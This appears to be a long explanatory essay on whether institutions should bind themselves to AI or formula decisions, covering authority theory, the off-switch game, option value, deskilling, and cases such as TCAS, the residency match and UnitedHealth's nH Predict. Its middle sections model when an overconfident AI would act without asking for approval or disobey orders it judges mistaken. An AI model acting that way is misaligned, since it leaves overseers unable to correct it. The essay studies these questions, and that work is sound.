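Himmelreich's claim about third parties doesn't follow from his advice to decision makers. Odysseus himself ordered his crew to tie him up. Even if it would be wise for a person to bind herself, that doesn't entitle anyone else to bind her. If her neighbor is much better at investing, she might be foolish to ignore his advice, but he still has no right to order her to sell her shares.

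Darwall (2011) argues against Raz, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, that the fact that people would do better by following someone gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for that person's authority over them. If he is right, an AI's track record can show that a doctor would be wise to follow it without showing that she has a duty to, or that anyone may compel her.

The third-party claim has better support when the decisions affect other people. The investor mostly risks her own money, so forcing her to follow good advice is paternalism. A judge who sets bail badly harms defendants and the public, who have grounds for complaint whether or not she recognizes her limitations. This argument doesn't depend on her having bound herself or on her own good.

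Anyone who binds others to an AI's decisions also needs the authority to do so. A hospital can direct its doctors because it employs them and answers for their patients' care, and a state supreme court can direct trial judges. A software vendor can't direct either group, even if its product makes better decisions than everyone who uses it. A third party may also have its own interests in imposing the commitment. A hospital saves money if its doctors stop reviewing cases, so it should have to produce its override records rather than simply assert that its doctors judge badly.

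### What is owed to the people affected?

An old objection to authority is that responsible adults should make up their own minds. Some philosophical anarchists conclude that no one can obey an authority and remain autonomous. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* sets this position against Raz's account. Raz replies that people use their own judgment when they decide whom to follow, just as they do when they rely on an instrument. His reply works well for a doctor who chose to commit herself to following an AI's decisions, but less well if her hospital made that commitment for her.

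But the patient's autonomy matters more here than the doctor's. Raz's independence condition protects choices that are a person's own to make, and whether to have an operation is the patient's choice. A hospital can stop its doctors from overruling the software's recommendation and still let every patient refuse it. A commitment that also took away the patient's right to refuse would fail Raz's condition, however accurate the software was.

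Raz's test also assumes that there are reasons an authority can follow more or less well. When people disagree about what matters, a track record can't settle who is right. Software may predict accurately how long each patient will live with a new liver, but the hospital must still decide whether to favor the patient who would gain the most years or the one who will die soonest without it. People can choose the goal first and bind themselves only to the AI's predictions, much as a court can choose its own cut-off for a risk score. This is harder with a language model that gives a single recommendation, because the recommendation already contains a view about what matters.

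Accuracy alone doesn't give anyone the right to rule. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that we should ask whether a system should have power over people before asking how fairly it uses that power. Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) objects that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists think that the fullest kind of political authority requires rulers and subjects to recognize each other as free and equal, which a risk score can't do.

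A defender of binding commitments can reply that the AI doesn't need legitimacy of its own if a legitimate body adopts it, as Kentucky's Supreme Court adopted the bail protocol. The public must then be able to check what that body is doing. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and the computational tools behind them. Kentucky's list of criteria easily meets this requirement because anyone can read it, but the requirement is much harder to meet with a large neural network.

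A person who loses her liberty or her benefits may also feel that someone owes her an explanation and should take the blame if the decision was wrong. The law professor Courtney Cox (2026) describes a dispute between "humanists", who defend a right to a human decision, and "machinists", who think people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Humanists often appeal to the explanations human judges can give. Cox is skeptical of this argument because judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do.

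Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for the decision, either. The European Union's data protection supervisor, in EDPS (2025), warns institutions not to use human involvement to deflect accountability for what a system decides. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that these humans can become scapegoats for failures they couldn't control. It would be more honest to hold the officials who made the commitment responsible. They had the power to choose otherwise, and they can explain why they trusted the AI with this kind of case and what its record was.

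Those officials may still be unable to say why the AI decided against this person. With a short list of criteria, they can point to the one she failed, but with an opaque model they may have only its error rate to offer, which is a weak answer to someone in jail. The lack of an explanation matters much less to a defendant whom the system has released. This is a reason to bind officials to an AI's favorable decisions before its unfavorable ones.

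## When is it worth keeping the power to stop or reverse the AI?

A court that wrongly releases a defendant can often have him arrested again, but it can't give back the months that a wrongly detained defendant spent in jail. Error rates alone don't reflect this difference, so an institution may have good reason to keep a human check on an AI that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, if the check prevents mistakes that can't be undone.

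### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built a simple model of what such a check is worth. An AI is designed to help a person but is unsure what she wants. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U could be positive or negative. It can act at once and leave her no chance to object, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The two share the same payoff:

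| | She switches it off | She lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AI waits | 0 | U |
| AI acts at once | U | U |
| AI switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

If she is perfectly rational, she blocks the action only when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting at once, because her veto removes only bad outcomes. It is strictly better whenever U could be positive or negative, even if the AI is highly confident that the action is good.

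Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting for a perfect human yields 9, so her check is worth 2. Now suppose she errs at rate ε, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Waiting yields

0.9(1 − ε) × 10 − 0.1ε × 20 = 9 − 11ε.

This is more than 7 only while ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. (At exactly that rate, a third of her vetoes are right, which is also what the break-even rule gives for these stakes.)

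"The Off-Switch Game," by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes whether an AI would leave its off switch alone, but an institution can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to keep a human check. The human in the model rules on one proposed action, so despite its name, the model describes overriding a single decision more than withdrawing the whole system.

They also worked out a version in which the person errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

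Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much her chance of approving an action rises with its value, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the chance that she reverses what the AI would have done. The check is valuable when the AI is unsure and she is more likely to approve better actions. It loses value when the AI has strong grounds for its choice and she often reverses it anyway, which is why a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

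### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI that receives a series of orders from someone who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The AI can obey each order, or use all of them to infer her goals and pursue them. If it accurately models what she might want and how she errs, inference never does worse on average than obedience, and it does better whenever she is not perfectly rational. The gain is eventually larger when her orders are worse, but it takes longer to appear because bad orders are poor evidence of what she wants.

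These results reverse if the AI's model leaves out something that matters to the person giving it orders. In simulations, an AI with such a gap could do worse than one that simply obeyed, and it disobeyed more often than it should have. For example, dosing software that can't represent a patient's wish to stay alert would count every doctor's decision to lower the dose as a mistake. Including irrelevant factors did much less damage, since an AI that did so still performed better than one that always obeyed.

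Milli and colleagues suggest a way for an AI to detect whether its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about. The AI obeys her first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. A complete model can explain almost any single order, so if it can't explain many of them, something is probably missing and the AI should keep obeying. They conclude that AI should eventually decide for itself when to follow orders, but that designers should make it err on the side of obedience until its models are better.

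### When an AI would skip a useful check

In the earlier example, suppose the AI puts the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 10%. By that estimate, acting at once yields 9.7 on average and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1ε, where ε is the person's error rate, so the AI will wait only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. If the person errs 5% of the time, the AI acts at once and gets 7 on average, when waiting would have yielded 8.45.

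Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, and the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose from. An institution should therefore use records of how often the AI and the staff have been wrong when deciding which actions need approval. If the AI asks for approval only when its own confidence is low, it will skip the check when it is confidently mistaken.

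*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can remove an AI's incentive to ask first. An AI assistant is considering a hotel booking that it thinks is worth between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once yields 40 on average, while asking a user who never errs yields 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. At any error rate above zero, an AI that is sufficiently confident the action is good will act without asking.

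Neth accepts that it can be reasonable to ignore someone who is probably mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to make AI safe even if designers couldn't specify what people want. If the result also depends on the AI's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth adds that the guarantee might also fail because some AIs might not value information. For example, an AI built to give extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Neth also grants that nothing in the design of current AI obviously corresponds to decision rules of this kind, so we can't predict much about how a given product will behave from either the guarantee or its failures.

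Human error isn't needed for the check to lose value. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a perfectly rational user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

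| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code can do little damage.

If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would get every case right and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues found that, in general, when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes it best for the AI to wait less often. A hospital therefore can't assume that a slightly better display will make its doctors' power to override the AI more useful.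 The example also supports letting the AI act alone where a mistake would do little harm and having it wait where a mistake could crash the system.

None of these models include any loss from consulting the human, but a doctor takes time to reply. If waiting for her lowers the payoff by 1 in the first example, her check is worth having only if she errs less than about 9% of the time, half the earlier limit. If waiting lowers the payoff by 2 or more, even a perfect check isn't worth having.

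### The value of finding out first

The off-switch game covers a single action, but an institution's binding commitment to an AI will cover many decisions, and the early ones may show whether the AI deserves that commitment.

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about nature. A government can clear a forest for farming now, or leave it standing and decide later. Clearing is permanent, and nobody yet knows how valuable the forest's species are. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing the average benefits of clearing and preserving is a mistake here, because it ignores what the government could learn by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.

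Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI is competent for some task. A competent AI gains 10 in each of two periods, and an incompetent one loses 50 in each. One period of experience reveals which kind it is. Doing without the AI counts as zero. The hospital has three policies to choose from:

- If it binds itself for good, it gets 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.
- If it binds itself but reviews the commitment after one period, it gets 9 − 5 = 4 in the first period. In the second it gets 9, because it keeps only a competent AI. The total is 13.
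- If it first observes the AI's answers without acting on them, and then binds itself if the AI proves competent, it gets nothing in the first period and 9 in the second.

Binding with a review is best, because the benefits start at once and the damage is limited to one period. Now suppose an incompetent AI would lose 150 in the first period, perhaps because its early mistakes would do lasting harm before anyone noticed them.

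| Policy | First-period loss of 50 | First-period loss of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Bind for good | 8 | −2 |
| Bind, with a review after one period | 13 | 3 |
| Observe first, then bind if competent | 9 | 9 |

Observing first is now clearly better. It overtakes binding with a review once the possible first-period loss is above 90.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 result as a comparison between two ways of choosing in the second period. Someone who has learned the truth picks the best option each time, while someone who hasn't must pick the option that is best on average. The option value is the difference:

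E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ and B₁ are the second-period benefits of going without the AI and of using it. In the example this is 9 − 4 = 5. It can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. The power to withdraw at the review is also worth 5, the difference between 13 and 8, because it saves a loss of 50 in one case out of ten.

People seem to follow this logic at least roughly. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect better information later will take a less irreversible position now. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) argues that this prediction holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it can fail for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

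Waiting also has value only if the institution learns something by it. If the hospital learned nothing from a period of observation, it would lose that period, and its total would drop from 9 to 4. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces the information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

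How much a hospital or court can learn by watching an AI depends on the task. Software that reads head scans can work alongside radiologists for a year, and the hospital can then compare the software's readings with what happened to the patients. A court can't learn nearly as much by running a risk formula in the background, because of the selective labels problem. A lender that wants to know whether builders will meet their targets once an AI's verdicts are final has to make the verdicts final first, though it could start with a few small projects.

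### Irreversible decisions and irreversible commitments

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, as when a surgeon removes a kidney. A commitment is irreversible if the institution can't get out of its promise to follow the AI. Either can occur without the other. A hospital might commit for only a month to following an AI's advice on removing kidneys, and a company could in principle bind itself forever to a spam filter whose decisions are all easy to reverse.

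The power to withdraw the system ends a commitment that has gone wrong, but it doesn't help patients who have already had the operation. In the table, the review adds 5 whether the first-period loss is 50 or 150, and the larger loss still lowers the total from 13 to 3. Decisions that can't be undone need protection before they are carried out. An institution can keep the power to override those decisions case by case, or leave them out of the commitment. It can be bolder with decisions it can correct later, provided someone looks for the errors.

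Delay can have permanent effects too. Global warming continues while governments wait for the science to improve, and its damage may be just as permanent as the spending needed to prevent it. This weakens the argument, discussed by the OECD, that governments should wait because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered. Similarly, a hospital that spends a year observing a good diagnostic system loses the patients the system would have saved in that time. The example above counts the hospital's results without the AI as zero, so observation appears to do no harm, but those results include the patients whom the doctors fail to cure.

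The case for waiting is therefore weak when the existing service is poor, the AI's errors are mild or correctable, and the institution can review its commitment soon. If a single bad period could outweigh the benefits of many good ones, the case for waiting is strong.

### Errors that every copy shares

The calculations so far treat each institution separately. But hundreds of hospitals may use the same model, and if one copy gets a case wrong, the others usually will too.

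Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a serious fault in its diagnostic software. If they all use different systems that fail independently, about one hospital has a fault in an average year, and the chance that ten or more do in the same year is below one in a million. If they all use the same system and the fault lies in the system itself, all 100 hospitals fail together in about one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average number of failures per year is the same in both cases. But patients of a single failing hospital can get a second opinion elsewhere, which doesn't help when every hospital's software has the same fault.

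Sharing a system also has advantages, because pooled records from 100 hospitals can reveal a rare fault much sooner than one hospital's records could, and a single correction fixes every copy. But someone has to be looking for faults, and if all 100 hospitals have bound their doctors not to override the system, they may have lost the reports that would have prompted them to look. If a doctor reports a correct override and the vendor then fixes the fault everywhere, that override can do far more good than protecting one patient. A hospital that estimates the value of overrides only from its own patients will miss this benefit.

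Withdrawing an AI system also becomes harder when everyone depends on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. The third condition is the hardest to meet for a hospital network that has no other way to read its scans. Switching off the system also doesn't undo what other people and systems have already done with its output.

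### When nobody can take the work back

A commitment can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The two-period example assumes that a hospital that withdraws the AI can go back to what it did before. If its doctors have lost their skills by then, going back is worth less. Suppose it is worth 30 less. The hospital will still withdraw an incompetent AI, since 30 is less than 50, but binding with a review is now worth 10 instead of 13. If the reduction is 50 or more, the hospital has no reason to withdraw even an AI it knows is incompetent. The commitment is then worth 8, the same as a permanent one, even though the contract still includes the review.

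There is some evidence of such a loss in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after it came into routine use. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study only compared one period with another, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

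A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
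| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it arrived.

The Norwegian result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a real loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the measure excludes the smallest growths, where doctors may depend on the software most. Most doctors also used the software for only about 100 procedures, although some experienced ones used it for around 300.

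In both studies, the doctors still did the colonoscopies themselves and decided what the marks on the screen meant. A binding commitment could take away much more of doctors' practice. Radiologists who may not change the software's readings have little reason to keep reading scans closely, and a hospital may stop hiring radiologists. In ten years, the people meant to take over if the AI fails might never have done the work alone.

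Loss of skill also distorts the evidence at a later review. As staff get worse, fewer of their overrides are right, so the AI looks better by comparison even if it hasn't improved. A committee that applied the break-even rule to those figures would extend the commitment, partly because the commitment had weakened the staff's skills. It could avoid this by comparing the AI with staff performance before the commitment began, or by paying some staff to keep practicing without the AI.

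### Nuclear and military decisions

The case for keeping human control is strongest for nuclear weapons. A launch is about as irreversible as a decision can be, and the loss from a mistaken one has no obvious upper limit. A binding commitment with a scheduled review is useless if the first mistake leaves nobody to hold the review. A government also can't usefully observe the AI before committing, because there are too few real nuclear crises to show how well it would handle one, and simulated crises test it only against situations their designers thought of.

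With stakes like these, even a fairly unreliable person's approval is worth requiring. Suppose an AI is wrong about only one proposed strike in 10,000, and a justified strike has a value of 10 while a mistaken one has a value of −50,000. In the off-switch game, human approval is then worth requiring as long as the person errs less than a third of the time, even if she errs thousands of times as often as the AI. This assumes that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. If a faulty sensor shows an attack and she sees only the AI's summary of it, she will probably approve the strike, and her approval will add no protection.

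There are two serious arguments against keeping the power to stop a military AI. The first is that automatic retaliation might deter an enemy better, just as builders take a lender's targets more seriously if nobody can waive them. But the lender loses little when its AI misjudges a building site, whereas a false alarm could start the nuclear war that the threat was meant to prevent. The second argument is about speed. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire its defenses, and if the crew must approve each shot, the delay could lead to the loss of the ship, which is irreversible. A mistaken shot can also kill people, for example if it hits a civilian aircraft, but the possible loss is limited, and commanders can restrict when and where the defenses may fire on their own. This argument supports letting machines fire without approval in some kinds of defense, but it doesn't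 support letting them start an attack.

China and the United States appear to agree with the general principle. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders had already agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

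The military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the November talks (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*). China's account did include the broader principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

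The two wordings could require different things. A military that can shut down its targeting system has it under human control, even if nobody approves individual strikes. Involving humans in every decision sounds more like case-level override, but an officer who approves targets faster than she can examine them is still involved in every decision. Without a written text, neither country can show that the other has broken its word, and each has less reason to trust the other to wait for a human decision before firing.

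## What happened when institutions bound themselves to follow a machine or formula?

Some institutions have put such commitments in writing and operated under them. Two of the five cases below involve AI: an insurer's tool that predicts how long patients need care, and an arbitration service that drafts rulings. The other three involve fixed procedures, which are easier to predict than AI but raise the same question of when someone may depart from the result.

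### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and checks every second whether one is about to come too close. If the danger is serious, it tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS runs on hard-coded rules rather than AI, according to RASG-PA's *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas.

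On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. The German accident bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

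- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend.
- Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- A copilot in the Tupolev pointed out that the system wanted them to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- The controller, who knew nothing of either TCAS instruction, told the Tupolev again to descend.

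The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Simulations for the investigation showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against TCAS's instruction. But the crew hadn't broken a clear commitment. International procedures left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, and the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important safeguards. The Boeing's operator based its training on American guidance, which told pilots to respond to TCAS at once in most circumstances. Each crew did roughly what its own manual or training favored, and together their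 actions led to the fatal collision.

The controller also had worse information than TCAS. His radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, so he couldn't have seen that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but observed that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

The rule is now much stricter. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British version of the European text, requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller says otherwise, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". The controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS, according to ICAO, the United Nations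 aviation agency.

The safety exception applies to the duty to follow the instruction, but a separate clause forbids pilots to maneuver in the opposite direction and has no exception. A pilot who stays level loses some of the separation that following the instruction would provide, but one who goes the other way may fly into an aircraft whose crew is relying on her to comply. She can't tell from the cockpit whether the other crew has an instruction too.

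TCAS had a flaw that contributed to the accident. The system can reverse its instructions if one crew isn't complying, but the version in use wouldn't do so while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, according to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from Europe's air traffic organization. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. In a simulation, the corrected system reversed its instructions, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had responded. Operators had until December 2015 to install the corrected version on older aircraft used in the European Union, according to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Regulators thus restricted pilots' power to override TCAS in individual cases but used their own power to correct the system, though the correction took more than 13 years to reach every aircraft.

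Pilots often fail to follow TCAS collision-avoidance instructions correctly, despite a strict rule that they must. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to check responses to 1,176 instructions. By the standard industry method, pilots were correctly following 38% of the instructions after eight seconds, and 55% of those that lasted at least 12 seconds. A second method, which allowed for the time an aircraft needs to change direction, put correct compliance at 55% after eight seconds. In another 31% of cases, the aircraft was moving the right way but too weakly. For plain "climb" and "descend" instructions, correct compliance never exceeded 33% by either method.

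Most of these failures were less serious than the Tupolev's. By the second method, pilots moved in the wrong direction in only about 5% of "climb" and "descend" cases. Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed farther apart vertically when pilots complied, which supports the rule. They didn't study why pilots failed to comply. According to RASG-PA, the reasons pilots commonly give include trusting the controller, believing they can see the other aircraft, and suspecting a malfunction. The advisory recommends that airlines with suitable Airbus aircraft let the autopilot fly the maneuver, which would enforce the commitment through the aircraft's design as well as rules and training.

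### The residency match

Most new doctors in the United States get their hospital training posts through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants rank the training programs they would accept, programs rank the applicants, and an algorithm pairs them using a fixed procedure that doesn't predict who will be a good doctor.

The algorithm tries to place each applicant in her first choice. A program with more candidates than places provisionally keeps those it ranked highest, and the rest try their next choice. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer City Hospital to County Hospital, and each hospital has one place. City provisionally takes Ana, then drops her for Ben, whom it ranked higher. Ana then goes to County. County may also have preferred Ben, but he would rather be at City, so he has no reason to make a private deal with County. In a simple match like this one, no applicant and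 program would both prefer each other to the result they got.

Both sides commit to the match result before they know what it will be. If they match, the program must offer the position and the applicant must accept it, unless the organizers grant a waiver (NRMP (2024)). NRMP's *Policies & Compliance* also requires programs to try to fill all their positions through this match or another national matching plan, so they can't offer their best places privately and use the match for the rest.

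An applicant and a program can't release each other from a match, even if both want to cancel. Under the rules for the 2026 match, only the organizers can grant a waiver or a one-year deferral, at their sole discretion (NRMP (2025)). This helps protect an applicant who may find it hard to refuse a program that asks her to "agree" to leave. It also protects other programs and applicants, who built their plans on the result. If private cancellations were easy, a program could keep looking for someone better after match day.

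The rules allow specific exceptions. Some doctors who have accepted a position that starts later can request a waiver to change specialty, but they must do so by the January 15 before training begins. A deferral requires the agreement of both the doctor and the program, and the organizers' approval. In spring 2026 the organizers began receiving waiver requests over visa eligibility, and NRMP's *Policy Corner* (2026) told programs to work with applicants on getting the visas before submitting a request.

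The National Resident Matching Program uses contracts and sanctions to enforce its match. *Program Noncompliance in the National Resident Matching Program*, a review of the 2013 to 2017 matches, describes how the organizers investigate and penalize programs that break the agreement. *The most common NRMP Match violations students make* (Altus, 2019) reports 130 investigations in the 2017 match and 87 confirmed violations in the main residency match, which filled roughly 30,000 positions. The count excludes unreported violations, but open defiance seems to be rare.

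In the 1940s, hospitals competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, sometimes two years before graduation. The match's common date and binding result removed most of the reason to rush. But a commitment that coordinates people well can still favor one side. Residents filed an antitrust suit in 2002, arguing that the match helped hospitals hold down pay, and in 2004 Congress protected the match from such claims.

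### UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving the hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled Americans. Unlike TCAS and the match, nH Predict makes statistical predictions about individual people, and the lawsuit over it describes it as AI.

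In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's prediction in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. If the target applied to every patient, staff could not add even a day and still meet it. If it applied to an employee's average, she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, staff who were formally allowed to depart from the prediction would have had good reason to follow it.

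UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. The company said the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions were based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The families of two deceased patients sued in the same month. They mainly allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgment to refuse care that patients were entitled to. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. If both figures are right, the insurer heard about very few of its mistakes. The 90% isn't the tool's error rate, though, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

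A Senate subcommittee's staff reported in October 2024, based on UnitedHealth's own records, that the company's refusal rate for this type of care had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't establish that the tool caused the increase.

The court has so far ruled on which claims may go ahead and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plan documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue in the contract claims that UnitedHealth broke this promise by using the tool (Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*).

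On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered broad disclosure about UnitedHealth's AI-driven claims process (ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). The company must hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The order lets the plaintiffs look for evidence for their allegation, but it doesn't decide whether it is true.

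In May 2026, the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for asking to represent a whole class of patients (US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth then asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs opposed this on August 17, pointing out that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026)). By then, nearly three years after the suit began, the court had not decided whether the tool replaced clinicians' judgment.

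If STAT's account is right, UnitedHealth used a kind of commitment device on its staff while promising its customers the opposite. Like an escape clause, the device allowed overrides but attached a penalty to them. Employees bore that penalty, while patients were harmed when staff failed to make a needed override. The arrangement gave staff no incentive to save their overrides for the patients who most needed them.

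### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a fixed program with no AI in it. The program ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of who owns a currency called ether. Investors used ether to buy tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of the fund that conflicted with it.

In spring 2016 the fund raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million. On June 17, someone found that the program paid out money before recording the payment. This meant an attacker could request a withdrawal and, on receiving it, repeat the request before the balance changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether.

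The fund's own terms made it hard to call this a theft, because the code had permitted every payment. Someone claiming to be the attacker made this argument in an anonymous letter. The terms had no exception for a mistake in the code. The fund's "curators" could decide which projects were eligible for money, but they could not reverse a withdrawal.

Ethereum's users could change its record, though the fund's terms didn't mention this. The record exists only because many computers run the same software, and their owners can install a different version. The fund's code kept the attacker from moving the ether for several weeks, which gave users time to debate. In an informal vote, about 87% favored returning the money, although holders of only a small share of all ether took part. On July 20, most of the network switched to new software that moved the fund's ether into an account from which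 investors could reclaim it. A minority stayed on the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the ether.

This decision overrode a single outcome by changing the system everyone relied on. It got investors their money back, but it split the network and showed that the promise to follow the code held only as long as most users wanted it to. An exception agreed in advance, such as a delay on large withdrawals during which a named group could freeze them, might have done less damage.

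The rescue didn't become routine. In 2017 a different bug froze about 514,000 ether, and a proposal to restore it failed. The commitment to leave the record alone therefore regained some credibility, perhaps because the first departure had been so damaging.

### An AI arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, usually before they know who will win. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely through documents. Both parties must agree to use it. The AI summarizes each side's case, lets the parties check that it has understood them, then weighs the evidence and drafts a decision.

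A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft award, can revise it, and issues the final version, so the parties bind themselves to a person's decision. US courts will enforce the award. They can set it aside for reasons such as fraud or bias, but generally not because the arbitrator got the facts wrong, so the human review is the main protection against an error by the AI.

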